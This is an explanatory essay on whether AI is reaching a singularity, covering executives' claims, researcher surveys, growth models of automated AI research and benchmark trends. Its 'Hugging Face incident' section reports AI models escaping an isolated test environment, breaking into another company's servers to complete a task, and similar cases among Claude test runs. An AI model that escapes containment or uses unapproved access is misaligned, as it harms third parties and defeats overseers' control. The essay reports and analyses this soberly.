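The July and December statements conflict, because nobody can be both in an event and on the eve of it. Altman seems to have mixed the two even within the December interview. In the fuller translation in 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026), he says that the strangest part of living through the singularity so far is how odd time feels. The December statement fits better with the June 2025 statement, since something falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before it reaches the singularity.

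In July, Altman may have meant a period of rapid change, and in December a particular turning point. If the turning point is an intelligence explosion, his December remarks imply that it has not happened, because he spoke of full recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a step not yet taken. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, quotes his doubt that people could safely "push the button on full RSI". Altman also wanted limits on how far it could go.

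Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold and no set date. Without a threshold, Altman could say we were "in" the singularity one month and "on the eve" of it a few months later without anything having changed, and nobody could prove either statement wrong.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July statement came when many people were ready to believe it. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test. They reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI said the models had looked there for material that would help them complete the test.

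Some people saw the incident as a sign of the singularity, and others dismissed it as a marketing stunt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk's July post was a reply to someone who had listed the break-in among recent advances. The stunt theory is hard to believe, because Hugging Face confirmed the intrusion and OpenAI had to admit that its own safeguards had failed. Hoque reports in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* that Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three occasions on which its Claude models had done something similar.

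Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Fortune that the incident met only part of the definition. The models had escaped, but they were still working on a task set by people, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. He thinks a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. Jackson is right about what happened, but his requirement adds yet another threshold. Good's intelligence explosion could start with a machine that had no goals of its own and designed a better machine whenever its owners asked.

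The incident showed that models could break into a real company without a person directing each step, and that they would use unapproved methods to complete a task. It also showed that OpenAI had not isolated its test properly. These are good reasons to worry about security, but they provide very little evidence about a singularity in any of the three senses, because a single break-in does not show how fast AI is improving, how far ahead people can predict, or whether AI is speeding up its own development.

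### Fixed weights and human-started training

In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney argue that today's systems cannot produce a singularity. They define it as the point where machine intelligence exceeds ours and begins to improve itself, so quickly that people can no longer predict or control it. They think current AI meets neither part of this definition.

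Riemer and Peter object to claims of self-improvement because a language model's weights no longer change by the time people use it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were unchanged afterwards. Making a model smarter takes another training run, with new data and tens of thousands of specialised chips, and people decide to start it. Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps by generating training data and writing some of the surrounding software, but they stress that people run the process.

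This description of deployed models is accurate, but it rules out only the narrowest kind of self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* counts a system as self-improving whether it edits its own files or builds an entirely new AI system. Good had the second case in mind when he wrote about machines designing better machines. A model with fixed weights could take part in that process, just as a human engineer can design a faster computer without thinking any faster.

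Whether people start each training run also matters less than how much of the work they do. Suppose researchers need 60 days to prepare a new model and 40 days to train it. If AI did 59 days' worth of the preparation almost instantly, a new model would be ready every 41 days instead of every 100, even though a person still started each run. Training would take 40 of those 41 days whether a person or a machine started it.

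Klainerman makes a similar objection more carefully, admitting that systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero got better at chess and Go by playing against itself, but people had designed its learning method. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further by repeatedly changing its own code and testing the result, and some of the changes make it better at finding later ones. AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms that developers use to train the language model it runs on. Klainerman concludes that none of these systems comes close to a general, self-sustaining acceleration.

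That is the right distinction, and Klainerman's conclusion is fair for the systems he names. His comparison with biology is less convincing. Chemists can make many components of a living cell but cannot assemble them into one that works, and he expects AI to have the same difficulty. But AI research already works as a process, with people doing the parts that machines cannot. Companies can automate it one part at a time and benefit from each step, whereas a partly assembled cell does not function.

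Riemer and Peter also object that humans and machines do not lie on a single scale of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask when one will pass the other. This is a strong objection to Musk's definition, but not to an intelligence explosion, which, as Chalmers pointed out, could depend on a single skill such as programming.

### What AI researchers think

Fortune (2025) reported in March of that year that many other researchers regarded the executives' predictions of imminent human-level AI as marketing. Dengel, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, thinks we are "far away from the singularity" and points out that Altman is a businessman whose statements attract investment. But people with less to gain also take the underlying idea seriously.

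The best evidence of this comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports 40- to 60-minute interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven were then working at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Unlike the podcast audiences, the participants received a definition of an intelligence explosion, under which the process eventually no longer needs people.

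Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would make every other risk arrive sooner. Almost as many feared that regulators and researchers could not keep up. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

People can take a risk seriously without thinking it has arrived or is even likely. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in sixteen of the interviews and mentioned limits on computing power in eleven. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. One doctoral student argued that nobody can reliably tell in advance which idea will change a field, so a model has little to learn from.

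Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. The company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion could make someone look like "a bit of a crackpot". That culture could distort academics' judgement, and working at companies that attract believers and need to impress investors could distort the company researchers' judgement too.

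The sample was small and far from random. Of the 182 researchers invited, 20 named this risk, which is 80% of those interviewed but 11% of those invited. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement", and others through recommendations. People who thought the subject was silly may have been less likely to agree to an interview. The study is therefore better evidence of why experts disagree than of how many hold each view. The interviews also took place before AI's mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

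The disagreement could last even if an intelligence explosion begins. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle the argument. An explosion could be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Outsiders may also have less evidence, since 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use.

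### Hope, fear and the public

In *VET*, the computer scientist Meredith Ringel Morris (2026) proposes sorting public claims about AI by valence, effectiveness and trajectory. Valence is how good or bad the speaker thinks AI is, effectiveness is how capable they think it is, and trajectory is how fast they expect it to improve, spread and affect society. Morris uses these three measures to describe four common positions in American media.

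| Position | Valence | Effectiveness | Trajectory | Morris's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hype | Positive | Strong | Fast | Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* |
| Doom | Negative | Strong | Fast | Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Denial | Negative | Weak | Slow | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's *The AI Con* |
| Normalcy | Neutral to positive | Moderate | Slow | Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* |

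Altman's December 2026 interview is harder to place than his essay because it combines the promises of Hype with one of the main fears of Doom. He still thought AI extremely effective and still expected rapid progress, although he was unsure how much slow experiments would hold back biology. His valence was mixed, since he predicted that society would become much richer and that the common cold would disappear, but doubted that unrestricted self-improvement would go well for people. In July he had sounded almost purely hopeful, so his view of the risks appears to have changed more than his view of the technology.

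The framework is useful for noticing such changes, but it cannot show whether a claim is true. Labels such as "Hype" and "Denial" suggest, before anyone has checked, that the speaker is exaggerating. The framework also puts all three senses of the singularity at the fast end of one scale, although a smooth acceleration and an intelligence explosion would require different evidence.

Americans are more fearful than Altman. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said that AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll the month before found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The 73% may include people who think this unlikely but are still somewhat concerned about it. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about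 AI in every one.

In a 32-country survey that Ipsos published in 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while those in Europe and North America were more nervous.

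## Would automated AI research speed itself up?

Economists study whether AI research would speed itself up once AI systems did the work, a question that executives' announcements and opinion polls cannot answer. They use a growth model that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general. In this model, a technology improves faster when more people work on it and more slowly as new ideas get harder to find. AI research could be a special case, because better AI software also does the work of more researchers.

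### The growth model

Chan and colleagues write the model as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

- *A* is the quality of AI software. Researchers usually measure it by how little computing power a given result takes, so software that needs half as much has twice the quality.
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which quality rises.
- *E* is effective research labour, which means the number of researchers, adjusted for their skill and speed.
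- λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team's percentage growth rate halves every time software quality doubles.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate of *A*, which is *A*^(−β) × *E*^λ. To keep this rate steady as *A* rises, a company has to keep adding researchers. If the researchers are people, it can add them only by hiring.

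Full automation changes where the labour comes from. Suppose a company's chips can run a million AI researchers, and new software halves the computing power each one needs. The same chips can now run two million. Labour is then proportional to software quality, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the model gives

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

where *c* is another constant, equal to *k*^λ. The percentage growth rate is now *c* × *A*^(λ − β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or in other words if the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the returns to research effort.

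Each time software quality doubles, automation supplies twice as much labour, but maintaining the pace of progress takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much. If *r* is 0.7, that is 2.7 times as much, so progress slows, whereas if *r* is 1.4, it is only 1.6 times as much, so progress speeds up.

The step *E* = *kA* is exact when an improvement makes existing systems cheaper to run. It is less certain when an improvement makes training cheaper, because the company then gets a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

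### A worked example

Chan and colleagues illustrate the model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. The values of λ and β are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes 76% as long as the one before.

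The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, based on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates how fast better software alone reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start | Software quality | Pace compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 2 | 1.3 times |
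| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.6 months | 8 | 2.3 times |
| 5th | 1.5 months | 14.1 months | 32 | 3.9 times |
| 7th | 0.9 months | 16.1 months | 128 | 6.6 times |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17.3 months | 512 | 11 times |
| 20th | 19 hours | 18.9 months | 1 million | 220 times |

After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

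The full series, 4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 + …, adds up to 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months, by which time software quality would have doubled infinitely many times. The curve is hyperbolic, like the one von Foerster and his colleagues fitted to world population. Chan and colleagues take the infinity as a sign that the model no longer applies, because researchers must solve some problems one after another and hardware can run only so fast. They also expect *r* to fall below 1 eventually, as software approaches physical limits. Nobody knows how much improvement is possible before then, and reaching even the tenfold pace requires the curve to hold until software is more than 350 times better.

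The example starts at today's pace, although full automation could suddenly increase the supply of research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On one research benchmark, models used about 500,000 tokens to do roughly a day's work by a human researcher. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, though this figure could be ten times too high or too low. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

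The model gives implausible results for such a jump. With λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would speed up progress 16,000-fold. Ho and Whitfill call a λ above 1 unrealistic and attribute it to a lack of data. They hope that the ratio *r* is more reliable than λ or β alone. But the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β as well as the ratio. If λ were 1 and *r* were still 1.39, progress would take about 23 months to become ten times faster. If λ were 0.5, it would take more than three and a half years.

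### Estimates of *r*

When software improves by a steady percentage each year, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the fact that new ideas become harder to find. In that case, *r* equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, used the number of published papers to measure research effort in computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean fully automated research speeds up. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would fade.

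Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort because it can miss relevant work from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique that came from computer vision, which a count of language papers leaves out. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency tripled each year. They gave computing two thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two thirds of research spending. In continuously compounded terms, effort then grew by 115% a year and efficiency by 110%, which makes *r* about 0.96.

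That result depends heavily on how fast software improved. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The table shows *r* for three estimated rates of software improvement, assuming research effort grew by 115% a year.

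| Estimate of software progress | Improvement per year | Resulting *r* |
|---|---|---|
| 700-fold in seven years | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Ho and Whitfill's figure | 3-fold | 0.96 |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 1.6 |

Current estimates of the speed of software progress differ enough to move *r* from one side of the threshold to the other. The estimates in the table cover different periods and measure somewhat different things, so they cannot show which value of *r* is right.

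Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. Tadepalli estimates the returns from efficiency improvements at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He then ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its plausible range, and 49% of the runs led to an explosion. The share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. The overall result leaves the question largely open, but the more useful finding is that measuring the speed of efficiency progress would reduce the uncertainty most.

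### Which way the estimates may be wrong

All of these estimates come from years when companies were rapidly increasing their computing power, and some software improvements work much better at large scale. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in a small training run but 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Some of the apparent software progress may therefore come from increased computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that software progress could slow substantially if computing power stopped growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the source of the 4.5-month doubling, has too little data to test for this effect.

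Other omissions could make the true *r* higher. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as further training on particular skills or better software for using tools. A more capable system may also be worth more than the model assumes. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little, and by the same reasoning one outstanding researcher might achieve things that any number of mediocre ones could not. But using intelligence as the measure of output could lower *r*, because intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency.

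Ho and Whitfill's paper counts leave out some research. The true *r* is higher than the estimate if that research grew more slowly than the research they counted, and lower if it grew faster.

The bias from computing power is the most worrying of these for predictions of an explosion from software alone, because they concern a period when computing power stays roughly fixed, and there are no data from such a period.

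### Growth that speeds up without reaching infinity

The twentieth doubling in the worked example takes 19 hours, but a company could hardly design, train and test a new AI system that quickly. The time this takes is central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University. He calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time.

If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. A vertical asymptote, where the curve goes to infinity at a particular date, therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough that the total length of all the generations is finite. Generations lasting 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, shrink too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

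Growth can also be faster than exponential without an asymptote, even in a model with no delays. Ord's example is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

where log is the natural logarithm. Dividing by *A* shows that the percentage growth rate is log *A*, which keeps rising as *A* rises, so this is faster than exponential growth. But the growth rate of *A* is also the speed at which log *A* increases. Log *A* therefore increases at a speed equal to itself, which makes it grow exponentially, and *A* itself is

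*A*(*t*) = *A*₀^(*e*^*t*)

where *A*₀ is the starting value and *e* is about 2.718. Starting from 2, *A* is about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. These numbers rise extremely fast, but *A* is finite at every date. Such growth could occur if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

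A lower limit on the time each doubling takes would rule out a singularity in the mathematical sense but would not make progress slow. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They would then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and computer speed would become infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, growth would instead settle at twelve doublings a year, a 4,096-fold improvement every year.

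Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. Progress would accelerate as automation shortened the generation time, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time could not get any shorter, and finally level off. He also warns that the returns may change later, so measurements over a limited period cannot establish how the process will end. An *r* of 1.4 today would therefore be evidence for an explosion but would not prove that one will happen.

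### Compute for experiments

The basic model includes the computers that run AI researchers but not those that run their experiments. If computing power stayed fixed while the number of researchers grew a thousandfold, many might have nothing to run their experiments on.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, better planning can make up for having few experiments. If it is below 1, fixed compute caps effective research effort, however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider fairly implausible in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

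Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute got much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily.

However, the companies' best models also grew enormously. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. Under this assumption about experiment size, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

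The data are too weak to show which of the two results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio *The Information* reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

The transformer's results suggest that experiments sometimes have to grow along with the largest models, since its advantage looked modest in small runs. In such cases, a shortage of compute could prevent researchers from discovering an improvement as well as from using it. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and they may get better at it.

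More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that this could keep making experiments faster. But the saving disappears if a company uses the efficiency gain to train a more powerful model and then needs correspondingly larger experiments.

Ho and Whitfill also consider a case between the extremes, in which σ is exactly 1. Extra labour then always helps, but fixed compute weakens its effect. An explosion now requires *r* multiplied by labour's share of research spending to exceed 1. They put that share at about one third, so their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for *r* give a product between 0.4 and 0.6. Chan and colleagues left compute out of the worked example for simplicity. Including it in this way reverses the example's conclusion, because each doubling would take 46% longer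 than the last instead of 24% less time.

Even with a compute bottleneck, there could still be a large one-off acceleration. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which labour and compute are mildly complementary. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold, enough to fit a decade of progress into four months, but progress could not keep accelerating beyond that.

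### Data

Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text for training will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided the problem by having models attempt tasks, checking the answers automatically and training the models on the results.

Much AI research suits this method, because an AI system can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. Feedback in biology is slower and less clear, so an explosion could be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating narrow capabilities, such as optimising AI software, from broad ones.

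It is also unclear how much past software progress came from better data and how much from better algorithms. Ho and Whitfill say they might think an explosion less likely if most of that progress came from data. But AI systems can filter out poor data and write new practice problems, so relying on data would not rule out a feedback loop.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

The condition that *r* must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that, when people still do some of it. In this model, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for research to speed itself up. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more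 and more tasks.

How much the tasks AI can't do would slow research depends on how easily extra work on other tasks can substitute for them. With Tadepalli's value for this substitutability, unlimited compute would raise research output about 6-fold if AI could do half the tasks, 370-fold if it could do 90% and more than 100,000-fold if it could do 99%. The bottleneck is much tighter in the arithmetic behind Thorstad's objection, where automating 90% of the work brings at most a tenfold gain.

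Tadepalli estimates the returns from capability at 3.45, well above the threshold, though the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate relies on the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. It assumes that recent growth in time horizons predicts how quickly the share of tasks left to people will shrink. That could be wrong if the last tasks differ in kind, for example because they require judging which ideas are worth pursuing. The model's 49% also does not account for bottlenecks in the compute that experiments and training need.

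In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) also model the rest of the economy, where discoveries in one field help others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. This finding describes what could happen, but there is little evidence about which research tasks will stay hard to automate or for how long.

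Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated AI research already sustains its own acceleration. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been about 9% per point, which is too low, although the feedback appears to be getting stronger. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs two of the economists involved, calls the calculation "very loose" and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

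### Training runs and work that cannot be divided

In the worked example, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, but the largest training runs can take longer than that. A company that had to train every new system from scratch could therefore not sustain that pace. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. Developers can keep improving a finished model with extra training and better tools, and they can use more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. Nobody has shown how much improvement either approach can produce.

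Only part of the work has shorter feedback loops. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) argues that AI agents may do well at improving prompts and the software around a model, where they can try ideas cheaply. The main training run is harder to improve, because testing whether a change works at full scale takes a long time and a lot of money. Ord expects gains from the quickest loops to run out if the model itself stays the same.

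Research is hard to speed up partly because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need to find improvements, install them, test them and then start again. Jones's model has no such limit, since enough researchers can always make progress arbitrarily fast.

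Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time, which rises as people find better ways to divide and combine the work. If this limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual conclusion about *r* still holds. If it rises more slowly, but still faster than software quality, an explosion happens later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress but will not make it accelerate indefinitely. With this limit, an *r* above 1 is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion.

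Automated researchers may be easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can share code and notes without years of training. Trammell expects this to greatly increase the number that can work together, but a one-time increase does not remove the limit on that number.

### Experiments that would pin down *r*

Ho and Whitfill think we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of the same historical data. Trammell proposes an experiment that would help measure λ. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and compare how much progress each group made in a fixed time.

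A similar experiment could measure β. Researchers would keep the number of agents fixed and start them from software of different quality, perhaps the best methods of 2020, 2022 and 2024. Suppose that doubling the number of agents speeds up progress by 40%, and that doubling the quality of the starting software slows progress by 30%. Then λ is log₂ 1.4, or 0.49, β is −log₂ 0.7, or 0.51, and *r* is about 0.94. The main difficulty would be finding agents whose training data did not describe the later methods.

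To test the bottlenecks, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each budget allows. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms. One reader replied that it would be more useful to study whether AI is overcoming the obstacles to real research, such as its need for large amounts of data. Such a study would help predict when full automation might arrive, but not whether progress would accelerate afterwards.

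AI companies could also publish much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues ask how fast software efficiency improves inside the companies, what share of technical advances AI produces, and how the companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Ord would also ask for generation times. Efficiency figures alone would not be enough because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out, a gain can come from better algorithms, better data or a larger training run.

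Small experiments cannot settle whether an improvement works at the largest scale. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing it at that scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

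## What measurements of AI progress show

Nobody has run the experiments needed to determine *r* precisely, but researchers have measured AI progress in other ways for years. Their results concern three quantities that people often confuse: the level of capability, its rate of growth, and the change in that rate. If the best AI system scores 174 on some index, that score is the level. If the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, that is the rate. If it then rises by 20 points one year and 30 the next, the rate is increasing.

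In an intelligence explosion, each round of progress comes faster than the last, so only the change in the rate of progress is directly relevant. AI can reach a very high level of capability through decades of steady progress, and rapid growth can continue at the same pace for years without each advance speeding up the next. Even a rising rate doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is happening, because companies can also speed up progress by buying more chips or hiring more people.

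To measure a change in the rate of AI progress, researchers need a scale on which equal steps mean equal improvements. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI works like temperature, where each additional degree Celsius is the same increase. Chalmers's proportionality thesis has the same problem, because gains that look constant on one scale shrink on another. Researchers usually treat a constant doubling time as steady growth, so an explosion would appear as doubling times that keep getting shorter. Lewis's objection is harder to answer for test scores and index points, which have no natural unit.

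### Time horizons

METR's researchers introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They pay skilled people to do tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each task takes. They then give the same tasks to an AI system and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from how long the task takes people. The system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which that chance is 50%.

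A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon METR first put at 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

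In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic's Jack Clark reports that time horizons rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours in early 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times for METR's original 170 tasks and a revised set of 228. The last column converts the doubling times for the revised set into growth per year.

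| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Growth per year, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Doubling times have shortened, as they would in an intelligence explosion, but a single speed-up in 2024 with steady growth before and after it would produce much the same table. Epoch AI finds that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by 40% in October 2024, around when developers began training "reasoning" models to work through problems at length. AI systems could do very little research then, so the cause was probably a better training method that people had devised. In 2025 METR also fitted a hyperbola to the time horizons of models released up to March of that year, but an exponential fitted much better.

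The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because of such revisions. METR thinks the new tasks are better.

METR also has few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on 5 of those, using estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements and warned that those above 16 hours are unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as saying that this model could work for "at least" 16 hours. According to Clark, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, had thought 100 hours by the end of 2026 was a reasonable guess. METR cannot tell from its tasks whether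 she was right. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore became unreliable just as companies began to delegate large amounts of research to AI.

Time horizons are also weak evidence of how well AI would do ordinary jobs. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times are new to each project, as a freelance contractor would be. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

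### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks to get around the limits of any single one. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch's statistical method uses the available scores to jointly estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. Harder benchmarks can then distinguish the strongest models when easier ones no longer do.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index, five points above the previous best, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch reported a week later that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched that score. In September Epoch had estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

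Epoch AI also finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with a 90% acceleration in April 2024. It considers this consistent with the 40% acceleration in time horizons. Both measures show an acceleration at roughly the same time, but the one in scores is more than twice as large. Some of that gap probably comes from the scales used, as Lewis would expect.

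Progress may have accelerated again since then. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models of November 2025, scores about 154, which is 20 points above the record a year earlier. That gain is about 1.4 times the 14-point trend. Two scores are weak evidence, though, since the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4.

### ARC-AGI-3

AI scores rose fastest in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an AI system into small, unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules or the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%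 on the standard setup.

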